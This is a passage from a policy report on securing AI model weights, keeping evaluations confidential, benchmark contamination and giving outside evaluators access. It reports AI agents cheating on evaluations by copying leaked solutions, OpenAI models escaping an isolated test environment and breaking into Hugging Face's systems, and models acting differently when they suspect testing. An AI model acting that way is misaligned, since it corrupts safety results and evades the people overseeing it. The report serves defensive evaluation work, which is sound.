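Model extraction is the attempt to reconstruct a model by querying it. One form is training an imitation on the model's answers, which SP 800-171 does nothing to prevent. Extraction can also recover some of the actual weights. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers obtained the exact final layer of a language model through its public interface, although that layer is a small part of the model. Egress limits do little to prevent imitation, because training an imitation takes far less data than the weights contain.

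RAND introduces query limits and monitoring across accounts at SL3. At SL4, the developer would also alter the output slightly, for example by adding noise to the probabilities that some interfaces report for each word. At SL5, the developer would make every reply take the same amount of time, because response times can reveal something about a model's internals. RAND considers these measures less reliable than most others on its list. Adding noise also inconveniences honest customers who need exact probabilities.

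### RAND's controls by level

RAND published these controls as examples of what each level might require, and later proposals, including the SL5 Standard, build on them. Each level includes the controls from all lower levels.

| Level | Storage and copies | Access | Transfer and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Weights stay inside the organisation, encrypted where practical | Access controls and a log | Ordinary cloud data centres |
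| SL2 | Servers only, strong encryption, control of stray copies | Physical security keys, a record of every sensitive action | No unencrypted transfers |
| SL3 | A few central locations on dedicated machines | Restricted interfaces, several approvers for each full copy | Output limits where staff can run their own code, for example 1% of the weights a year |
| SL4 | Physically separate storage | Specialised interface hardware, a 24-hour wait for changes to its code | A hardware limit on all output, for example 5% a year; confidential computing |
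| SL5 | Complete isolation except for copies in public use | Supervision of everyone who enters | Strict limits on any outside connection, defences against leaks through timing and emissions |

The 1% figure at SL3 applies to one kind of interface, while the 5% figure at SL4 applies to every connection, so the higher figure does not mean the control is looser. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold if all the others fail.

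RAND did not intend the list as a standard that an organisation could pass. Its experts agreed less about the higher levels and the stronger attackers. RAND also warns that strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so excellent confidential computing does not protect a developer whose weights can be stolen from an unlisted backup.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's own controls in unusual detail for a developer. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model was dangerous enough to need them. The paper describes the controls as of that date, and they may have changed since.

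Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls. Employees who need access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Company devices run only approved software. Anthropic calls its limits on data leaving its network (egress limits) "preliminary" and gives no figure for them. It expects to lower them until even a thief who had seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It also says that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving the network, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

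The standard aims to protect against criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and employees who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 includes insider threats, so Anthropic's stated aim falls short of SL3 in this respect, although the second approval gives some protection against insiders.

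Anthropic holds several security certifications that required audits, including ISO 27001. External auditors reviewed the initial design of the new controls and suggested improvements, and hired specialists try to break into its systems. But neither the general certifications nor the design review shows that a finished control, such as an egress limit, would stop a theft. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks, which suggests that some controls did not yet apply everywhere.

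In its replies to Reuters about its shared code repository, OpenAI was much less specific and did not say how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

The SL5 Standard's acknowledgements list OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former head of security at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues state that the people listed do not necessarily endorse the document, so the list is not evidence that any of the three companies has adopted its controls. An institute or customer that wants better evidence could ask each developer for its limit on total outbound data as a share of the model's size, who can raise that limit, and the result of outside testers' last attempt to move a dummy file as large as the model past it.

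## Keeping evaluation tasks and results confidential

Egress limits do little to protect evaluation material, because a few hundred test questions and their answers fit in one email. Leaked questions or answers spoil the test, because later models may train on them. Leaked methods, transcripts or results may show an attacker what a model can do, how testers got it to do it, or which requests get past its safeguards.

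Leaking an evaluation can ruin it as a test and can also help attackers. A leaked arithmetic test carries only the first risk, but tests of dangerous skills carry both. For example, a transcript in which a model explains how to carry out an attack stays dangerous even after the evaluator stops using the question. Developers also rely on tests of dangerous skills when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

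### How test tasks escape

Many tests in training data were never secret. Researchers publish a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) so that others can use it, and developers then collect it from the web along with other training data. Deleting the original doesn't help once exam sites and forums have copied it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. For 13.8% of the questions, the top five results contained both a substantial part of the question's wording and the exact answer.

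A private test can leak through ordinary use. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send it the questions, so the developer receives a copy of the test. Contractors who write questions can also leak them, for example by pasting a draft into a commercial chatbot to see whether it is hard enough.

Models that can browse the web or run programs may also find answers during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI searched its old test transcripts for cheating. In hacking challenges from past competitions, OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published solution and copied the secret string that counted as the right answer. OpenAI's o3, which had to fix an old software bug, looked up a newer version of the software in which the bug was already fixed. CAISI had also accidentally left one solution string in a configuration file,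 and agents found it.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, distinguish five ways in which information about the answers can inflate a score.

| Type | What gives the answer away | What can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The training data include the question | Keeping the question private |
| Derivative | The training data include the document on which the question is based | Questions that combine several sources |
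| Temporal | The question asks for a prediction, but the training data include the outcome | Questions whose outcome nobody knew when the training data ended |
| Distributional | The question is new but follows a very familiar pattern | Varying names, numbers and details, and comparing the scores |
| Acquired | The model finds the answer during the test | A clean, isolated test environment and a review of transcripts |

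Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. A hospital could keep every question in a medical test secret and still get inflated scores if it wrote the questions from published case reports that the model was trained on.

### How much contamination researchers have found

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence. The researchers studied four base models, which have finished their main training but have not yet learned to act as assistants, and tend to continue whatever text they receive. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer.

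ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a spelling mistake from one problem. It also reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a science test. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked questions, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, dropping it from first to last among the four models.

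The adjusted score may understate ERNIE's ability, since the model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the count of leaked questions is probably too low, because it ignores paraphrases. These benchmarks are public, so the results show what can happen after a test is published but don't measure how often private tests leak.

The researchers also looked for knowledge of hidden grading rules in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which gives an AI agent a task on a computer but hides the tests that grade its work. An AI judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. In a music task, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the permitted range of each of four voices, although its instructions had not mentioned ranges. This evidence is weaker than word-for-word copying, because a model that knows choral music might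 guess the ranges, and a newer model may guess better.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often agents that search the web came across benchmark answers. Their main agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older medical benchmark, but to only about 1% in the newer MedXpertQA. It got 97.5% of the exposed MedMCQA questions right, compared with 87.3% of all MedMCQA questions. The researchers estimate that such leaks raised overall scores by 4% at most.

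Other measurements are smaller still. When the company Scale AI blocked agents from Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15% on the contaminated questions, which made up about 3% of the total. Overall scores would therefore have fallen by half a percentage point or less. These figures come from the original paper, as quoted in Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*; NIST reports the 15% drop without limiting it to contaminated questions. Hamin and Edelman found successful use of leaked solutions in 0.3% of transcripts for the hacking benchmark and 0.1% for the bug-fixing one, and they treat both figures as minimums.

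Contamination can thus be negligible for one model and decisive for another, and an evaluator may not be able to tell which afterwards, so it is safer to prevent contamination than to rely on detecting it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models were trained on test questions and then trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. As the further training went on, one common detection method became worse at telling exposed questions from unseen ones. Its score fell from 57% to 53%, where 50% is chance. A method that uses a second model for comparison still scored 88% after the shortest training, but outsiders often lack a suitable uncontaminated model to compare with.

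### Protecting a test from drafting to retirement

Before anyone writes the questions, the evaluator should decide how many to publish. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, publishes its method and 30 example questions but keeps the other 112 questions private. Across 28 models, accuracy was 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the private ones, so the public set was not easier. The paper acknowledges that this comparison does not test for contamination.

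The evaluator also needs separate practice questions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute before February 2025, describes how its testers try different prompts and tools to bring out a model's full ability. They use separate tasks for this work and for the final test, because tuning on the final questions would overstate what the model can do. This also helps keep the final questions secret, since each practice run that used them may send them to the developer's servers again.

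Once the questions are written, the evaluator should encrypt them and store the answer key separately, under a different encryption key. Encryption is useful even for a public test. If the evaluator publishes the encrypted file with its password next to it, people can still use the test, but a program that gathers plain text for training data will collect only unreadable text. This won't stop an agent that can read the password and run a decryption program, so the password for a private test has to stay off the web.

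Each file should also contain a canary string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else. A developer can search its training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its first half, it has probably trained on something that contained it. Evaluators should also keep the string out of articles about the test, because a model could learn it from them without seeing any of the questions. The string does not help if a developer does not look for it, or if someone retypes a question on a forum without it. In 2023 OpenAI reported that parts of BIG-bench, a public benchmark with a canary string, had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake.

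Before sending questions to a developer's interface, the evaluator needs a written agreement that the developer will not store the prompts and replies or train on them. The AI Security Institute calls this a non-logging guarantee. It should cover backups and any cloud company involved. It must also address safety monitoring, because a system that saves suspicious prompts for review will save most of a test about weapons. An outsider can rarely confirm that a developer kept the agreement, so the evaluator should send only the questions, score the replies on its own machines, and keep some questions unused for later models.

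#### Running the test

The machine that runs the test should contain no answers and have no access to sites that do. The evaluator should remove old solutions, version histories and leftover files, and supply any software the agent needs from a local copy so that the agent has no reason to go online. People or software should then check the transcripts for cheating. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* reports that CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it gave AI reviewers a list of the known ways to cheat on each benchmark. People then checked the successful cases that the reviewers found.

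Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show why instructions and a closed test environment are not enough. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, an unreleased OpenAI model publicly posted benchmark results it had been told to keep private. In a separate test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

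An evaluator should assume that a capable agent may try to reach anything connected to the test. The evaluator should therefore keep the answer key, scoring program and stored results on machines that the agent has no account on and no connection to. After each run, the evaluator can send the agent's output to the scorer, but nothing should come back until the test is over. Angulo and colleagues note that a transcript cannot prove the agent stayed inside the test environment, because an agent that breaks out may be able to alter the transcript. The evaluator also needs a separate record of network traffic that the agent cannot edit.

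#### Retiring exposed questions

An evaluator should record who has seen each question and stop scoring questions that become public. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using an entire benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from public software projects. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

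Retiring questions one at a time can save the rest of a test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of an ageing benchmark's useful information comes from the few questions that are still difficult and unexposed. New questions can replace the others. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) checked whether three leading models had already seen its newly generated problems by asking them to guess parts that they could not work out from the rest of the question. The models succeeded much less often than on existing benchmarks.

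New questions make scores harder to compare over time, so the evaluator should run the old and new versions of a test on the same models before switching. Researchers who intend to publish a test can keep it private until then. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) did this with a financial test and also compared models whose training data end at different dates. Unusually high scores among the later models can be a warning sign of a leak, though those models may simply be better.

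### FrontierMath and the funder who could see the answers

In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a separate set of 50.

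Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only after the benchmark launched. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the outside experts who wrote problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. Most of the experts believed only Epoch would use their work.

In a statement included in the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. OpenAI has said it did not use the problems to guide the development of o3, and there is no public evidence that it did. But Epoch was still finalising the 50-problem set when it published its explanation, so nobody could have used that set to check the record score when OpenAI announced it. A developer can also benefit from seeing a test without training on it, for example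 by choosing training material on similar subjects.

Most of this dispute was avoidable. A written contract could have banned training on the problems and named everyone who would see the answers. Epoch AI could have told the contributors before they started, and finished the set of 50 before anyone announced a score. It now discloses OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and has made only 12 of the 338 problems public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page describes a later collection of unsolved problems, for which Epoch sells access to the programs that check answers and promises not to give any customer exclusive access.

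### Storing dangerous questions and transcripts

A test of whether a model can help with a weapon may itself contain hazardous information. The evaluator should keep the test in its own compartment, away from the general library of tests, and give each question writer access only to their own subject. The general library can hold a code number and a contact name for the test.

Transcripts need at least as much protection as the answer key. The key contains what the evaluator's experts already knew, but a transcript may also include steps or corrections that a capable model added. Notes on how testers got the model to answer are also sensitive, because an attacker could try the same approach on the released product.

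Automatic scoring creates a less obvious leak. The AI Security Institute uses AI models to score replies against expert-written marking guides that state what a correct answer must include. If another company runs the scoring model, that company receives both the dangerous reply and a description of the correct one. Evaluators should score this material with a model on their own machines, even if that model is somewhat less accurate, and have experts check a sample of the scores.

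The institute also uses proxies, which are safer tasks that require similar skills, when a direct test would be dangerous. A leaked proxy does less harm, but experts have to confirm that success on it predicts the dangerous skill, or the evaluator will learn little about the risk.

### What to publish

An evaluator can publish a finding in full, summarise it, delay its release or restrict it to named readers. The information's grade limits these choices, but most reports contain several kinds of material that need different treatment.

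| Material | Usual choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score of a released model | Publish | Users need it, and they can try the model themselves |
| Test method | Summarise | Readers can judge its quality without seeing the questions |
| Score of an unreleased model | Delay until release | It could add to competitive pressure |
| A way past the safeguards | Delay until the developer fixes it | Attackers could use it immediately |
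| Transcripts with dangerous instructions | Restrict | The harm does not expire |

A delay in publishing evaluation results should have an end date. Pistillo and Stix note that OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after releasing the model. Until then, people were using the model without the report.

Secrecy seriously hampers science and public oversight. Outsiders cannot repeat a test they cannot see, and Wang and colleagues consider public benchmarks essential for reproducible research. Errors in private tests may also go uncorrected for longer. Epoch AI's June 2026 update to FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems, few of which outside mathematicians had been able to examine. Secrecy can also hide an embarrassing result, as can an excessive confidentiality grade.

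Under California's SB 53, large developers regularly file reports with the state on the risks of using their models internally, but the state does not publish them and the law sets no minimum standard for their contents, according to Transformer. "There's no way to know from the outside," Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told the publication.

The usual reply is that developers can publish a report in layers. In the 2024 Frontier AI Safety Commitments, companies pledged to be transparent with the public and to share more detail with trusted bodies such as governments. Pistillo and Stix describe a similar arrangement in Anthropic's policy at the time. Most staff would see a redacted summary of a model's capability report, a smaller group would see nearly all of it, and the public would get the key findings when the model came out. They also cite the Frontier Model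 Forum, an industry body, which warned that transparency "can create information hazards in high-risk domains".

Layered reports answer much of the objection if at least one reader of the full version is independent of the developer and free to say publicly that the public version is misleading. The public version must also state what it leaves out. Angulo and colleagues offer a form for this, on which an evaluator can mark a type of contamination as "unknown" and explain that the information is withheld. They had outsiders examine 38 published documents. None addressed all five types of contamination, and only 13% fully described how the testers had run the model. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so these figures are approximate.

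Layered access only partly restores replication, because a chosen partner can repeat the test but everyone else has to trust that partner. This limitation seems acceptable for a test about weapons but hard to justify for a test of general reasoning, since the evaluator could publish the old questions whenever new ones replace them.

### One result in three versions

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on 120 private questions about troubleshooting biology lab work. The model gets 75 right, or 62.5%, while human specialists average 45%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval for the model's score is about 54% to 71%. Testers also find a style of rephrasing that gets past the safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts, and the developer fixes the weakness before release.

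| | Public version | Partner version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone, from release day | Government testers and selected evaluators, before release | About ten named people |
| Capability | 62.5%, with the range and the specialists' average | Scores by topic, with a few harmless sample questions | Every question, answer and transcript |
| Method | Number of questions, who wrote them, attempts allowed | Tools and general style of prompting | The exact prompts that worked best |
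| Safeguards | Testers found a weakness, which the developer has fixed | The type of rephrasing and its success rate before and after the fix | The exact wording |
| Contamination | Questions kept private; knowledge from published papers not ruled out | Which outside organisations have seen the questions | The full access log |
| Left out | Topic scores, prompts and transcripts, because they could help an attacker | Exact prompts and transcripts | Nothing |

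The public version gives the actual score because customers will soon be able to form their own impression of the model, and a vague phrase such as "some improvement in biology" would conceal that the model beat specialists. Only partners receive the scores for each topic, which would show an attacker where the model is most useful.

The developer should write the restricted version first and cut it down to make the other two, so that the three do not contradict each other. Someone outside the product team should read all three and check that the public version gives a fair impression. As with research papers, that person should also check the public version against the developer's earlier publications. If one report says that the model beat specialists in two of ten topics and a later paper names the eight in which it did not, anyone with a list of the topics can work out the other two.

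## Giving outside evaluators access to a model

Many developers let outside companies, non-profits or government institutes test their models before release, because the public has little reason to trust a safety claim that only the seller has checked. These testers need some of the information that the developer otherwise restricts to a few employees, so the developer must decide how much to share and how to keep it from spreading further.

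### Why a model's replies are not enough

An evaluator with black-box access sends questions to a model and reads the replies. This can uncover many dangerous skills, but it easily misses rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If the interface also reported log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, the evaluator could calculate the chance of that exact answer without waiting for it to appear.

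A model may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested, a problem called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem that Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. A tester who could only send questions and read replies could not have run this experiment.

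In some models, a suspicion of being tested does not appear in the text they produce. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model and estimated the rate of unstated evaluation awareness at 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the model's text. Such methods can be wrong, but they require access to the model's internals, which an evaluator who sees only text does not have.

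### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing. It combines the three into access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
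| AL1, black-box | Replies, written reasoning, versions without safety training, the option to switch filters off, basic documents | Dangerous answers, and material for training an imitation |
| AL2, grey-box | Log-probabilities, further training on the evaluator's own data, the filters' responses, descriptions of internal tests | Details of the model's design, and ways to remove or evade its safeguards |
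| AL3, white-box | Activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer), gradients (which show how changing each weight would affect the output), the filters themselves, full internal reports | Enough to reconstruct parts of the model, and much of the training method |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define this precisely. Charnock and colleagues interpret it as at least AL1. They consider AL2 the current state of the art and "clearly within reach" of the leading companies. In January 2026 they wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They based their levels on public information, so the levels may not match the access developers provide privately.

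A higher access level is not always more dangerous. AL1 includes "helpful-only" versions of a model, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. Someone who stole a login to one of these could immediately get help with a cyberattack, whereas log-probabilities from the ordinary version would mainly interest a rival developer. Assessing each item separately is therefore better than approving a whole level.

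The code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that failed. Allowing more time uses more of the developer's staff time and may delay a release. It also keeps accounts open longer but does not reveal any new kind of secret.

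### What could go wrong at each level

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same levels to map the security risks. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the study in May 2026 with support from Google. The researchers held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including staff of AI developers, evaluators and cybersecurity specialists. The study covers testing of closed models by companies or independent researchers, but not access by government regulators and law enforcement.

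Hurel and colleagues identify seven categories of risk:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by planting hidden behaviour.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets past the safeguards without altering the model.
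- **Accidental exposure:** a mistake reveals sensitive information.
- **Credential compromise:** an attacker obtains an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** access continues after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of the others.

Their matrix rates each type of access for each of these risks. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access, and "low" means that the access contributes only indirectly. Read access to the model's internals rates high for theft, and write access rates high for manipulation. Access to evaluation data rates high for accidental exposure, while ordinary querying rates low. Hurel and colleagues consider write access the riskiest type overall, and querying and evaluation data the least risky. Evaluators should therefore guard against careless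 disclosure, such as emailing test results, at least as much as against sophisticated theft.

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some of the threats are hypothetical, because developers disclose few incidents. Two of the real examples involve access that a developer had granted. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In July 2025 Business Insider reported that a contractor working for Anthropic had left open a folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning its models. The article gave no evidence that anyone had misused the guidance. The LLaMA leak is the more serious case, because Meta could not recall the copies.

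The study also divides responsibility for controls between the developer and the evaluator. The developer alone is responsible for technical controls, such as logins that expire automatically. The two share responsibility for contractual controls, such as a duty to destroy data, and for most procedural controls. The exception is procedural controls against capability reconstruction, for which the developer decides who needs to know what and reviews patterns of queries. The study makes the evaluator solely responsible for none of the controls, although only the evaluator can secure its own laptops and staff.

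The list of controls also has no entry for model manipulation, despite the high rating for write access. A developer can deal with most of this risk by giving the evaluator a separate copy of the model to alter, keeping that copy on the developer's servers, and deleting it after the test. The evaluator's changes then can't reach customers.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a developer asks a six-person testing company whether its unreleased model deliberately underperforms on hacking tests. The time limits below are suggestions.

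The developer and the outside testers first agree in writing on the question to be studied, the model version, the dates and what the developer may publish. They also decide what happens if the testers find an unexpected danger. Hurel and colleagues recommend that testers report it to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and that research done in good faith have legal protection. The developer names one employee to answer the testers' questions, so that they do not lose days finding the right person.

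They then choose the least access that can answer the question. The testers need the model's replies and its full written reasoning. They also need to read its activations on some tasks, since the model might not write down that it is holding back. They do not need the weight files, the training data or permission to change the model. The agreement should let them request more access if the first results are unclear, and the developer should answer within two working days. Otherwise, a low first estimate of the access needed could leave the question unanswered.

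The developer then vets the company. The Frontier Model Forum said in its 2025 report on outside assessments that assessors must show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. The developer therefore examines how the company stores transcripts, protects its devices and screens its staff. It also asks which other developers the company works for, because testers may unintentionally carry know-how from one client to another. A company this small cannot assign separate staff to every client, so the contract has to state what its testers may reuse. The developer should not use vetting to reject testers who have criticised it.

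Each tester receives a named account that requires a physical security key and expires on the last day of testing. A shared login would be simpler, but nobody could tell who had used it, and cancelling one person's access would lock out the whole team.

The testers work in a controlled environment on the developer's servers, where they can analyse activations but not download them in bulk. The developer should install and try out the testers' software in this environment before the testing period starts. Otherwise, installation could take up three days of a one-week engagement.

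The developer wants to log what the testers do, but a complete log would include the private questions that the evaluator wants to keep out of future training data. To avoid this, the developer could see only the account names, times and amounts of data, while an independent party could keep an encrypted record of the contents and open it only after a suspected breach. The developer's misuse team also needs to know about the test, or it may block the accounts when the testers ask about hacking.

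The developer then gets ten working days to review the draft report. It can correct factual errors and mark details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but it cannot change the conclusions. The published report should note any deletion that removes evidence.

After that, the company returns or destroys the developer's documents and its own sensitive transcripts, including backups, and confirms this in writing. Destroying everything would prevent anyone from checking a disputed result later, so the two sides might leave one encrypted copy with an independent party and set a date to delete it.

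The last step is to revoke any remaining access. The model accounts have already expired, but the evaluators may still be able to use shared folders, chat channels and building passes. The developer should try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, then search for forgotten accounts a month later.

### Testing on the developer's premises

For white-box work, evaluators can go to the developer's office instead of connecting remotely. They work with an escort in a supervised room, use the developer's machines, and take away only notes and results that the developer has checked. Charnock and colleagues point out that auditors and inspectors in other industries routinely work under similar arrangements.

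On-site testing keeps the weights in the building, but it does little to protect the evaluators' private questions. Evaluators have to load them onto a machine the developer controls, and one of the developer's employees may be watching the screen. Evaluators may also find it harder to use their own tools or consult absent colleagues. This method is best when the evaluation concerns the model's internals and the test material is not secret.

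### Private tests on private models

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that sensitive evaluations usually require either the evaluator to reveal its questions or the developer to hand over its model weights. With a secure enclave, an area of a machine protected by confidential computing, they can avoid both. The developer puts the model in, the evaluator puts the test in, and neither can read what the other supplied.

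*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a small trial of this idea in 2024 by OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. People spent nearly all of that time reviewing and approving the computation, while transferring the files and running the test took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The outside researcher could also see the model's design, which a developer would normally want to hide.

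In August 2026 Google announced a pilot in which both it and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

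Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud machine and pays for it. This gives that party no special power except to switch the machine off.
2. Each party obtains a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and compares it with the fingerprint of the version it expects.
3. If necessary, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and test, so that they can write compatible code.
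4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and the scoring code. Nothing runs until both parties approve it.
5. The enclave runs the test, sends overall scores to the evaluator and shuts down.

The approval step is difficult because each side may want to hide some of its code. The software lets a party black out passages that use only functions from an approved list, such as basic arithmetic. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side can approve the code without reading all of it.

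OpenMined reports that the evaluators in the pilot could not see the weights and that Google could not see the questions or the replies. This is the participants' own account of the system working as designed, and it provides little evidence of how the system would hold up against a determined attacker.

Trask and colleagues argue that breaking the protection would require the cloud company and the chip maker to collude. The TEE.fail attack, however, needed physical access to a server but no help from the chip maker. In this pilot, the cloud company was Google, the party the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from. Nothing suggests that Google tried such an attack, but an evaluator with more sensitive questions should choose a cloud company that does not own the model.

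The pilot leaves other practical problems unsolved. An evaluator who receives only overall scores cannot read the transcripts to check whether the model cheated or refused to answer. The evaluator also needs proof that the uploaded weights belong to the model that customers will use. The developer could prove this by publishing a fingerprint of the weights and using the same file for the evaluation and the product. The largest models run on many chips at once, and the team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about a model.

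### The dispute over access

Developers limit access partly because model weights could be stolen. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that leading models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which gives their owners a strong commercial reason for caution. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary", which depends on the purpose of the test.

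Apollo Research replies that limited access will let dangerous models pass evaluations. It asks for the model's full written reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, permission to fine-tune, and access to activations. If a developer has a way to make its model less aware of being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have an equivalent. It argues that outside evaluators should get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can show that the outsiders do not need it. The Forum, by contrast, expects evaluators to prove that they are ready for privileged access.

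Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Apollo carries out these evaluations and the Forum's members are the companies being tested. Apollo's figures show that deeper access can change a result, but not how often an outsider would catch a danger that the developer's own testers, who already have that access, had missed. That is hard to measure until more outsiders get deeper access.

Security is a strong argument against handing over weight files, but a weaker one against letting vetted testers study activations on the developer's servers. It does not justify giving an evaluator one week instead of four. The reasons for that are mostly cost and the release schedule, and developers should say so instead of citing security. Apollo proposes isolated test environments to address security concerns but leaves their design to future research.

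Outside testing before release still depends largely on the developer's consent. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision reportedly caused concern within the government and the institute, which had worked with Anthropic before.

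Developers and evaluators could publish, with each evaluation, the access the evaluator requested, the access it received and the developer's reason for each refusal. This would make such disagreements easier to judge, because readers could see whether a model passed after four weeks of study, including its internals, or after four days of questions.

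## How government institutes hold and pass on developers' information

A government AI institute has obligations that a private testing company does not. Members of the public can request its records under freedom of information law, and other agencies and allied governments may want to know its findings. It also usually tests models from several competing developers. Before sharing an unpublished result, a developer needs to know who could read it and what the institute may do with it.

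### The UK's AI Security Institute

Developers give the AI Security Institute (AISI) access voluntarily, so the limits on its use of their information depend largely on what the two sides agree. AISI also has secrets to protect, so it wants to tell a developer enough about a test to trust the result and fix any problem, without revealing its full method. When AISI described its early work, before February 2025, it was still deciding how to tell developers about findings that might affect national security, so a government could know something about a company's model that it hesitates to tell the company.

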